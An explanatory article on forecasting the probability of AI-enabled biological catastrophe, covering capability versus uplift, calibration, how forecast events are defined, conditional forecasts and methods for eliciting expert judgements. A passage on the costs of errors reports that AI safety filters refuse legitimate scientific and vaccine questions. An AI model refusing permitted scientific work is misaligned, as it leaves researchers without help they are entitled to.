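# Calibrated probability estimates of biological risk from AI systems

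## What the estimates are and why their calibration matters

Biological risk from AI is the possibility that an AI system will help someone cause a large disease outbreak, for instance by helping them make or release a pathogen. Some researchers estimate the probability that a specified catastrophe of this kind will happen within a specified period. AI companies already test their models' biological skills, and these estimates are one way to decide whether the test results call for stronger safeguards.

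For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. When the same experts assumed that AI had matched a top team of human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about why laboratory experiments with viruses go wrong, their median rose to 1.5%. If these rates held steady, 0.3% a year would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% would mean one about every 67 years.

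The lower figure is a baseline risk, the estimated probability without the AI capability in question. The higher figure is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if some other condition is met. Both are judgements rather than measurements.

### Capability, uplift and probability of harm

People arguing about AI and biology tend to conflate a model's test score, the help a person gets from the model, and the chance of a catastrophe.

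A capability score is the share of test questions that a model gets right. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the VCT, while the latest models reach 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Each score applies only to the questions used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 VCT questions that need an image, and warns against reading its result as a score for the whole test. When models did worse than experts, companies could use low scores to help rule out danger, but high scores do not establish danger in the same way, because answering questions about an experiment is different from getting it to work.

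Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task that access to an AI system causes, compared with other tools such as the internet. Measuring it requires human participants and a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The tasks stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). When the researchers afterwards pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a mild hindrance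 to more than a doubling.

Models seem to help novices more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices a series of tests that included the VCT. With a model's help, the novices scored 28% on it, according to the Hindustan Times. That is above the experts' average but about half what the latest models score on their own. The novices may have used different models, so the gap is only indicative, but it suggests that users fail to draw on much of a model's capability.

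Uplift figures also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations from the Active Site trial and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill may have been caused by bad advice from the models, so a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

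The probability of harm depends on factors that neither tests nor trials measure: whether anyone with the skill wants to use it, whether that person can obtain what the plan requires, whether the police intervene, and whether the pathogen spreads. Skill is not the only barrier. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. The same article quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Estimating the chance of an epidemic from real-world uplift is a further step. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes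 if AI lets 10% more science graduates synthesise an influenza virus.

Forecasters who have tried to answer expect the risk to rise by a smaller factor than the uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The panel's median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk.

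Test scores translate even less directly into risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the VCT, found that o3 had already met the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast. Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different panel, using a slightly broader definition of the event, and the median was 0.3% again rather than 1.5%. The comparison is loose because different people answered, but it is still a good reason not to infer a probability of catastrophe from a benchmark score.

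### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, state the rule for any probability *p*: events that the forecaster declares to have probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. In symbols, for every value of *p* that the forecaster uses,

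Pr(event happens | forecast = *p*) = *p*.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It depends on how the forecasts rank events, not on the exact probabilities. A forecaster can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

Medicine has thousands of outcomes to check predictions against, and many of its models rank risks well but get their size wrong. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe algorithms that separate high-risk from low-risk patients well but overestimate the risk for every patient. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, adds that two models can rank patients almost identically and differ sharply in calibration, and that the badly calibrated one will mislead any decision that depends on the absolute risk. The same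 can happen with estimates of biological risk. If an excellent forecaster rated a list of scenarios between 0.01% and 1%, and every number were then multiplied by ten, the ranking would be just as good even though every estimate would be ten times higher.

The opposite failure, a forecast that is calibrated but uninformative, is easier to overlook. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days. The other forecasts 50% every day. She is calibrated too, because it rains on half of those days, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) uses a more realistic example, comparing a forecaster who uses only long-term averages with an ideal model that makes full use of today's conditions. The two are equally well calibrated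 and differ only in the information behind their forecasts.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the kind of epidemic in the 2025 survey happens in 0.3% of years over a very long run. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.3% every year. Forecaster B looks at which AI models are in use and how well their developers guard them, and gives 0.1% in six years out of seven and 1.5% in the seventh. B's average is also 0.3%, and if epidemics occur at the rates B forecasts, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But A can't help a government judge whether a new model has changed the risk, because A would give 0.3% with or without the model. A's forecasts would also stop being calibrated if AI is raising the true rate, because the long-run average would then be too low.

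Calibration is a minimum requirement, not proof of expertise. Foster and Hart describe a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a procedure with no knowledge of meteorology can generate forecasts that are guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The usual standard is stricter. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means making their forecasts as definite as they can while their probabilities still match what happens.

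### A break-even example

How much a badly calibrated estimate costs depends on the decision that hangs on it. The figures in this example are invented. A safeguard on AI models costs $2 billion a year and removes two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If *p* is the annual probability of the catastrophe without the safeguard, then the safeguard avoids an expected loss of *p* × 0.667 × $1,000 billion each year. It pays for itself when that exceeds $2 billion:

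*p* > 2 / (0.667 × 1,000) = 0.003, or 0.3% a year.

| Estimate of *p* | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.67 billion | $2 billion | Do without it |
| 0.3% | $2 billion | $2 billion | Break-even |
| 1% | $6.67 billion | $2 billion | Adopt it |

Two of the invented figures are at least plausible in size. In one scenario of the 2025 survey, the median expert's estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% cut, if AI companies had safeguards in place and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million a death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of about $830 billion.

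An adviser who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 1% will make opposite recommendations about the safeguard, even if they agree completely about which models and years are more dangerous. Real estimates differ by at least this much. The middle half of the first answers that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%. Righetti's 90% interval for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, before any further help from AI, runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. The break-even point lies inside both ranges. If all the estimates had fallen between 2% and 6%, they could have differed by a factor of three and still justified buying the safeguard.

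In the formula, *p* must be only the part of the risk that the safeguard can reduce, because a safeguard on AI models does nothing about an attacker who would never have used one. With a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5%, that part is at most 1.2 percentage points. A buyer who used the baseline instead would, by coincidence, land exactly on the break-even point and have no basis for deciding. Forecaster A's forecasts would have the same result every year, because they are always 0.3%.

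Errors in either direction do harm. An estimate that is too high holds back research and useful products. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A filter that blocks weapons work is therefore likely to block some vaccine work too. METR lists refusals of legitimate scientific questions among the drawbacks of safeguards, and expects them to matter more as AI becomes more useful to science. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Transformer, would leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of the training data entirely. He grants that some research would suffer but suspects that the trade is worth it. Whether he is right depends on the probability of biological harm from AI. The British government recently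 gave its AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million of public money both to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

When the estimate is too low, people are left without enough protection against a catastrophe. METR observes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself if a later trial gives bad results, but that this doesn't work for a release that nobody can roll back. An estimate that is too high is also easier to notice, because scientists will complain within days if a model refuses their questions, whereas one that is too low looks just like a correct one until an epidemic occurs.

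### What the probability of a single event means

The figure "0.3% in 2028" is better understood as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the epidemic given what that person knows. It is hard to interpret as a long-run frequency, the classic reading of probability, because 2028 will happen only once. Someone who holds a 0.3% degree of belief should think $3 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the epidemic happens, assuming the epidemic would not change the value of money.

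A degree of belief can change when someone learns something new, even if nothing else in the world has changed. After Parry and colleagues told their panel the result of the Active Site trial, the median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial gave the panel new information but did not make an epidemic less likely. Two people with different evidence can also hold different probabilities without either being mistaken, and an epidemic in 2028 would not by itself prove that 0.3% was the wrong estimate.

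Calibration measures frequency across one person's forecasts instead of across repetitions of one year. If a forecaster gave a 1% probability to each of several hundred unrelated events, we can check whether about one in a hundred happened. Nobody has such a collection for catastrophic epidemics, so the evidence has to come from her forecasts about other things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) encounters the same difficulty with predictions of human-level AI, which is also unprecedented, and warns that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Calling the 0.3% estimate calibrated is therefore a claim about the people who produced it and their method, and it relies on an analogy with questions that have been resolved.

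Estimates given in words can't be checked even that far. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. No later event could show that phrase to be wrong. Righetti lists clarity among the advantages of numerical forecasts, and cites a description of much of the writing on terrorism as "rather vague and imprecise predictions". "Low" could mean 0.1% or 1%, and in the example above only the higher figure would justify adopting the safeguard. "Significant" can also mislead because it has a technical meaning. When Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in completion of the core tasks, they mean that chance could easily have produced the gap they saw. Their 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes effects most people would call significant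 in the everyday sense.

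## Defining the event to be forecast

A numerical probability is clearer than a verbal one only when everyone knows which event it refers to. Forecasters define the event with resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging whether it has happened. Researchers who study biological catastrophe have used quite different criteria, which is one reason their estimates differ.

### The choices in a definition

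Most definitions begin with a number of deaths, and the number chosen can change which group of forecasters appears more worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks. Its 169 participants included 14 experts on biological risk and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts. The experts expected 3.4 biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 2. For attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters' medians for state and non-state attackers added up to about 0.19.

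The rule also needs a method for counting deaths. Righetti counts excess deaths, those above the number expected without the outbreak, over three years. Parry and colleagues accept $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths, so their definition includes outbreaks that kill few people but do that much damage by closing borders and factories. Under their wording, even a livestock disease that killed nobody might qualify. A money threshold needs a named source for the damage estimate and a decision on whether the estimate includes a monetary value for lost lives.

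The definition also has to specify the actor. Righetti's classification runs from untrained individuals with at most $1 million to state-linked teams with up to $10 billion. He estimates the risk only from "lone wolves", defined as one to five people who intend harm and don't take direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

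Some cases are hard to classify by type of actor. The XPT's organisers asked separately about state and non-state actors, and defined a non-state actor as any person or organisation without a direct, official affiliation to a recognised government. A group with secret state backing would presumably count as non-state. Williams raises the possibility that some experts were also thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen itself, which might count as neither. It is also unclear whether such a release would count as "human-caused".

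Accidents can make up a large part of the total. The XPT medians for laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050 were 0.5 events among experts and 0.68 among superforecasters. If these were added to the figures for attacks, escapes would make up roughly an eighth of the experts' total and a quarter of the superforecasters'. Safeguards against the misuse of AI would not prevent these escapes.

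The definition also determines which past cases count as precedents. XPT teams disagreed about whether to include attempted and suspected attacks. Most teams included only events that would have met the question's criteria, which gave them a historical rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons.

A forecast for a fixed period needs a rule for events that straddle the period's end. A pathogen released in November 2028 might not kill its 100,000th victim until the following year, so "an epidemic in 2028" could refer to the release or to the deaths. A forecast for one country needs a similar rule, because the release and the deaths may occur in different countries. A government can't estimate its national risk by multiplying the global probability by its share of the world's population, since an epidemic that starts anywhere may reach the country.

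Somebody has to decide whether the event happened, and the origin of an outbreak may stay in dispute for years, as Covid's has. The XPT's organisers planned to ask a panel of experts how likely it was that each deadly outbreak came from a laboratory. If the panel said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. The panel would not have to reach a verdict, but several doubtful outbreaks could add up to one whole event even if nobody had established that any of them came from a laboratory. Participants were also forecasting the opinion of a future panel, which may be wrong.

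### Three definitions compared

| | Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 survey | Parry and colleagues, later survey | Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years |
| Actor | Any human cause | Any human cause | One to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation |
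| Accidents | Summary specifies only "human-caused" | Included | Excluded |
| Period | 2028 | 2028 | One year |
| Place | No limit stated | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Estimate before any further AI capability | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Some events in Righetti's definition fall outside the other two, so the last row does not show that lone attackers account for half of the risk. An epidemic started by a lone attacker that killed 20,000 people would meet Righetti's definition, but it would meet Parry and colleagues' definition only if it also did $1 trillion in damage. A leak from a state laboratory that killed 200,000 people would meet Parry and colleagues' definition but not Righetti's.

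Righetti's restriction on the actor probably matters more than his lower death threshold. His 90% interval for deaths from a lone-wolf epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, which implies that only about 5% of such epidemics would kill fewer than 100,000. Excluding states, larger groups and accidents removes many more cases.

The two estimates of 0.3% are easier to compare, but they are still for different events. If "human-caused" means the same thing in both surveys, any epidemic that meets the 2025 definition also meets the later one, so a consistent person would give the later event at least as high a probability. The equal medians could mean that the $1 trillion alternative adds very little probability, or that a less worried panel answered the broader question. To find out which, the same panel would have to answer both questions.

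Estimates conditional on more capable AI are even harder to compare, because their conditions also differ. The 2025 survey's 1.5% is conditional on AI reaching a particular score on the VCT, while Righetti's 1.0% is conditional on AI enabling another 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helping attackers plan.

### Attributing the event to AI

None of these definitions mentions AI. To forecast an "AI-enabled" epidemic, a researcher would need a rule for deciding whether AI had enabled it. Finding a chatbot's answers on the attacker's laptop wouldn't prove that it had, because the attacker might have succeeded with textbooks alone. The rule depends on what would have happened without AI, which no investigator can observe. It would be easier to determine whether the attacker used AI at all, but as AI becomes an everyday tool, almost every attacker will have used it for something.

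The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking about all human-caused epidemics, first with no condition and then assuming that AI had reached one of thirteen capabilities. The 1.2-percentage-point gap between its two VCT medians is a first estimate of AI's contribution.

Strictly, 0.3% is the wrong number to subtract. It is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI acquires the capability. If E is the epidemic and C is the capability, then

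Pr(E) = Pr(C) × Pr(E | C) + Pr(not C) × Pr(E | not C),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Take a forecaster who holds both medians and gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time. Then 0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × Pr(E | not C), which makes Pr(E | not C) about 0.17% and the difference 1.33 points. The formula is also a check on consistency: nobody can hold both medians and give the capability more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already uses up the whole 0.3%. It is simpler to ask people directly for their forecast if the capability does not arrive.

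Even the corrected difference is not the effect of the capability. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight gives the example of a play-money market on the war in Ukraine. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone and 5.4% if it did not. The most likely explanation is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian aircraft. But a declaration might also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and therefore more likely to escalate in other ways. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes this as the difference between observing something and doing it. A conditional probability gives the chance of a launch once we observe a no-fly zone, which may differ from the chance if someone imposes one.

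News that an AI model has matched the best virologists would likewise suggest that AI is advancing quickly in general, that freely downloadable models will soon catch up, and perhaps that safeguards are lagging behind. In an invented example, AI progress has a 30% chance of being fast and is otherwise slow. The capability arrives in 80% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. The annual risk of an epidemic is 1% if progress is fast and 0.2% if it is slow, and the capability itself doesn't affect it. If the capability arrives, the chance that progress is fast rises to 77%, and the right forecast is 0.82%. If it doesn't, that chance falls to 9% and the forecast to 0.27%. The forecast is about three times as high when the capability arrives only because its arrival is evidence of fast progress.

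*Prediction Markets are Confounded* likens this to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause produces a correlation between two things that don't affect each other. The difference can instead understate the harm done by the capability, because fast progress might also bring better vaccines.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to stock once a capability has appeared can use the conditional forecast as it stands, because anything else the capability's appearance indicates about the risk is also relevant to the ministry. A company deciding whether to add a safeguard needs to know how much the safeguard would change the risk, and the conditional forecast may be badly wrong about that.

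Question writers can reduce the problem by setting the condition well before the outcome, which prevents the outcome from causing the condition but leaves common causes in place. The 2025 survey did this, with tests in early 2026 and an epidemic in 2028. The wording of the condition also matters. The institute's memo describes results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. A model that had passed the test a year earlier would satisfy the second description but arguably not the first.

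Another method is to hold a likely common cause fixed. When the institute asked about safeguards and DNA screening, it told the experts to assume throughout that AI had already enabled a given share of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even so, governments might pass a screening law because of a near miss, and the law would then indicate danger as well as reduce it. The same problem arises in dynomight's example of a climate treaty that becomes law because emissions are already rising.

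Researchers can't assign catastrophes at random, but they can randomise access to AI, which removes common causes of access and skill. The imagined repeats of the Active Site trial that Parry and colleagues used are therefore good conditions for a forecast, because they would isolate AI's effect on skill. The step from skill to outbreak risk is still an ordinary conditional forecast.

A questioner could instead ask directly how the risk would change if a company removed its safeguards and everything else stayed the same, which is a causal effect. The company will either remove its safeguards or keep them, so nobody can check the answers for both cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) likewise distinguishes observable conditions from "counterfactual" ones, which can't be observed.

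Conditional questions also help when a forecast may change what people do. A high estimate may prompt a government to act, and the estimate may then turn out too high because of that action. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each possible policy, much as climate scientists project temperatures for different levels of emissions. Williams counts the lack of such conditions as a limitation of the XPT, whose participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a way of choosing conditions, in which experts build a simplified network of the questions whose answers would be most informative.

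### From one year to ten

An annual probability *p* becomes a probability over *n* years through the chance that nothing happens. Each year passes without the event with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* years in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and

probability of at least one event in *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An annual risk of 0.3% compounds to 3.0% over ten years, and an annual risk of 1.5% compounds to 14%. Multiplying by ten gives nearly the same answer for small risks but overstates larger ones. A ten-year probability *P* converts back to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10). Several XPT teams extrapolated in this way from the historical rate of natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. That rate is about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of such an epidemic by 2100.

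XPT forecasts such as "0.5 laboratory escapes by 2050" are expected numbers of events, so they need a different conversion to probabilities. If escapes are independent and the panel is certain about each one, the probability of at least one escape is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. When *m* is 0.5, the probability is 39%.

The formula for annual probabilities assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. Growing AI capability violates the first assumption. If the risk is 0.3% a year for five years and then 1.5% a year for five, the ten-year probability is 1 − 0.997^5 × 0.985^5, or 8.7%, nearly three times what the starting rate implies. An estimate for 2028 therefore can't be used for the 2030s. The forecaster has to estimate the risk for each year, multiply together the yearly probabilities that the event doesn't occur, and subtract the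 result from one.

The years are not independent when the forecaster is unsure of the underlying rate, because an error in one year's estimate is repeated in all the others. Suppose that the 1.5% annual probability is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a steady 0.1% and a steady 2.9%. The ten-year probability is then 13%, instead of the 14% calculated by assuming independence. Over a decade, this assumption causes a much smaller error than ignoring growth does.

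### A badly written question and its repair

Consider the question "Will AI cause a major bioterror attack in the next few years?" Two people could agree on every fact and still answer it differently. A better version might read:

> Will people release a pathogen in 2029, deliberately or by accident, that causes more than 100,000 excess deaths worldwide within three years of its release? A panel of seven named experts will decide by the end of 2033, using the World Health Organization's central estimate of deaths. The answer is yes if the panel's median probability of a human release is at least 50%. Forecasters give two probabilities. The first assumes that researchers repeat the Active Site trial, publish the repeat before 2029, and find that at least 25% of novices with AI and at most 10% of those with only the internet complete the core tasks. The second assumes that they publish a repeat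 before 2029 with any other result. If nobody publishes a repeat by then, both forecasts are void.

| Original wording | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI cause" | Two forecasts, for different trial results | Nobody can observe whether an attack would have failed without AI |
| "major" | More than 100,000 excess deaths in three years | Readers would otherwise supply their own thresholds |
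| "bioterror attack" | Any release by people | Investigators may trace a pathogen to a laboratory without learning the motive |
| "in the next few years" | A release in 2029 | A release in December counts even if most of the deaths come later |
| No rule for deciding | A panel, a deadline and a 50% rule | A dispute over the origin could otherwise leave the question open for ever |

The 50% rule gives a yes or no answer, which makes the forecast easier to score. But an outbreak that the panel thought 30% likely to have come from a laboratory would not count, whereas the XPT's rule would have counted it as 0.3. The definition also needs to state whether "release" covers a scientist who catches a virus while sampling wild animals and carries it home.

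## Eliciting and combining the judgements of experts and forecasters

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers usually ask a group of people, most simply with a questionnaire. An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford asked participants how likely an engineered pandemic was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which reports the survey, warns that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand.

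Structured elicitation is meant to remove avoidable errors. The organisers choose and train a panel, ask its members for private estimates, share the members' reasons with one another, ask for second estimates, and combine those into one number.

### Choosing and training the panel

Subject experts know what the laboratory work involves and why past attacks failed, but they rarely find out whether their probabilities were right. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links overconfidence to the frequency and kind of feedback that people get, and gives weather forecasters as an example of a well-calibrated group. Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, whereas nobody who studies biological attacks gets such quick feedback.

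*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes a growing body of research indicating that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. Superforecasters have such records, but they mostly earned them on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% seldom mattered.

Research on outbreaks offers some help in choosing between experts and forecasters. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes a study from early in the Covid pandemic, in which both experts and laypeople tended to underestimate the toll in Britain, but the experts were more accurate and better calibrated. But a group on the forecasting website Metaculus appears to have beaten specialists in infectious-disease modelling on several Covid questions. Experts seem to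 do better than untrained laypeople, but no better than well-practised ones. Panels on biological risk therefore tend to include both experts and superforecasters.

Recruitment can bias the result. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably take the risk more seriously than the average biologist, and sceptics may decline to spend hours on a threat they consider imaginary. Righetti asked 11 people to review his estimates and tried to counter this bias by picking six experts whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the other five, all superforecasters, and he did not know their views in advance.

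The Good Judgment Project, which excelled in a forecasting competition run by the American intelligence services, credited its calibration to its incentives and the make-up of its teams. It also found that training and teamwork helped. For biological risk, a training session might include practice questions with known answers, exercises in converting percentages to odds, and a close reading of the resolution criteria.

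### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members answer a questionnaire privately. The organisers circulate the answers and the reasons for them without names, and the members answer again. This continues until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Because members don't know who gave which answer, a famous professor has no more influence than a junior colleague, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. The method is also cheap and spreads evidence that only one member had.

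The main weakness of showing panel members one another's forecasts is that they may move towards the middle simply because they can see where it is. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again three months after the first round. Of the 65 people who returned, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the estimates ended up much closer together. By then the members had seen both the results of the Active Site trial and one another's forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from evidence and how much from conformity.

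Righetti's review was similar to a two-round Delphi. He advised participants to spend about five hours on it. They began with a ten-minute "flash" estimate, then read the evidence for each quantity in his model and gave a low and a high value for it. After seeing the model's result from their inputs, they could replace it with an "all things considered" answer. He then shared a summary of everyone's results and reasons, pointed out clear errors, and invited revisions. The participants also read a draft containing his reasoning. He acknowledges that such detailed information may anchor people to the author's view. Their medians were close to his, but this agreement would be stronger support for his estimates if they had worked without his draft.

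The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Australian researchers developed, adds discussion to the private rounds. Members first study the question alone and give their lowest and highest plausible probabilities, followed by a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes them consider reasons for both lower and higher values before they settle on a best guess. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the anonymous answers to bring out evidence and misunderstandings, not to reach a consensus. Each member makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates mathematically.

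Discussion helps panel members notice when they disagree only about the meaning of a word. It also lets a confident talker influence the others, which Delphi largely prevents. IDEA is probably better when the question is complicated and the panel is small enough to meet. Delphi is probably better when the panel is large or its members are likely to defer to one another.

Both methods usually give every member equal weight. Cooke's classical model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to people who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the panel doesn't. For each one, an expert gives a value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers create four bands. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true values fall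 in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest. The model measures the distance between the observed shares *s* and these expected shares *p*:

*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

With *N* seed questions, an expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. For large *N*, this is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*.

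Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A's 90% ranges contain eight of the true values, four on each side of her medians, and of the other two, one is below her range and one above. Her calibration score is 0.83. Expert B's ranges contain four of the true values, and of the other six, three are below his ranges and three above. His calibration score is 0.002. The model multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. B would need an information score more than 400 times A's to get the same weight, but information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

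Cooke's model has the advantage of testing the panel, so influence depends on performance instead of reputation. But ten or so questions are a small sample, and one or two people can end up with nearly all the weight. The model also suits quantities, such as the number of people who can perform a laboratory technique, better than one-off events. To test directly whether a panel's estimates of 0.3% are calibrated, the organisers would need more than 300 questions with that estimate to expect even one event.

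Good seed questions for biosecurity are hard to find. Organisers could ask panellists to predict the results of an unpublished trial, next month's case count in a current outbreak, the number of laboratory accidents in a forthcoming government report, or the next AI model's score on a biology benchmark. Parry and colleagues took a similar approach, ranking their panel on 12 questions with known outcomes. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel.

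Choosing the most accurate people lowered the estimate a little but left most of the disagreement. The middle half of the top group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. One reason may be that questions about laboratory performance, such as how many novices will complete a task, don't test what someone knows about motives, such as how many people want to start an epidemic.

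### Asking for very small probabilities

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%. They may round a belief of 0.1% down to zero, or up to 1% because that feels like the smallest sensible answer. Some survey forms force this rounding by accepting only whole percentages. People also anchor on any number in the question, and many treat 0.1% and 0.01% as the same answer, "very unlikely", although a government might reasonably spend ten times as much on the larger risk.

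Organisers can ask for odds instead, such as 1 in 1,000. They can also provide a logarithmic scale, which places 1 in 100 as far from 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000 is from 1 in 10,000, or a list of events for comparison. Righetti gave his reviewers a list that included the yearly chance of a pandemic the size of swine flu (about 1 in 20), the chance that a random American is a neurosurgeon (1 in 60,000) and the yearly chance of being struck by lightning (1 in 1,000,000). A reviewer who has written 0.002% can then ask whether a lone attacker really is about as unlikely to cause an epidemic this year as a random American is to be a neurosurgeon.

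The evidence that the format matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular format. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public about catastrophic risks, and were surprised that the answers were so far lower in odds than in percentages. At least one of the formats must have misled people badly. Percentages may have prompted them to round up, but comparison events are also anchors, and a list of extremely rare ones may lower the answers. Experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible to these effects, because experts often already have a view and superforecasters use probabilities all the time.

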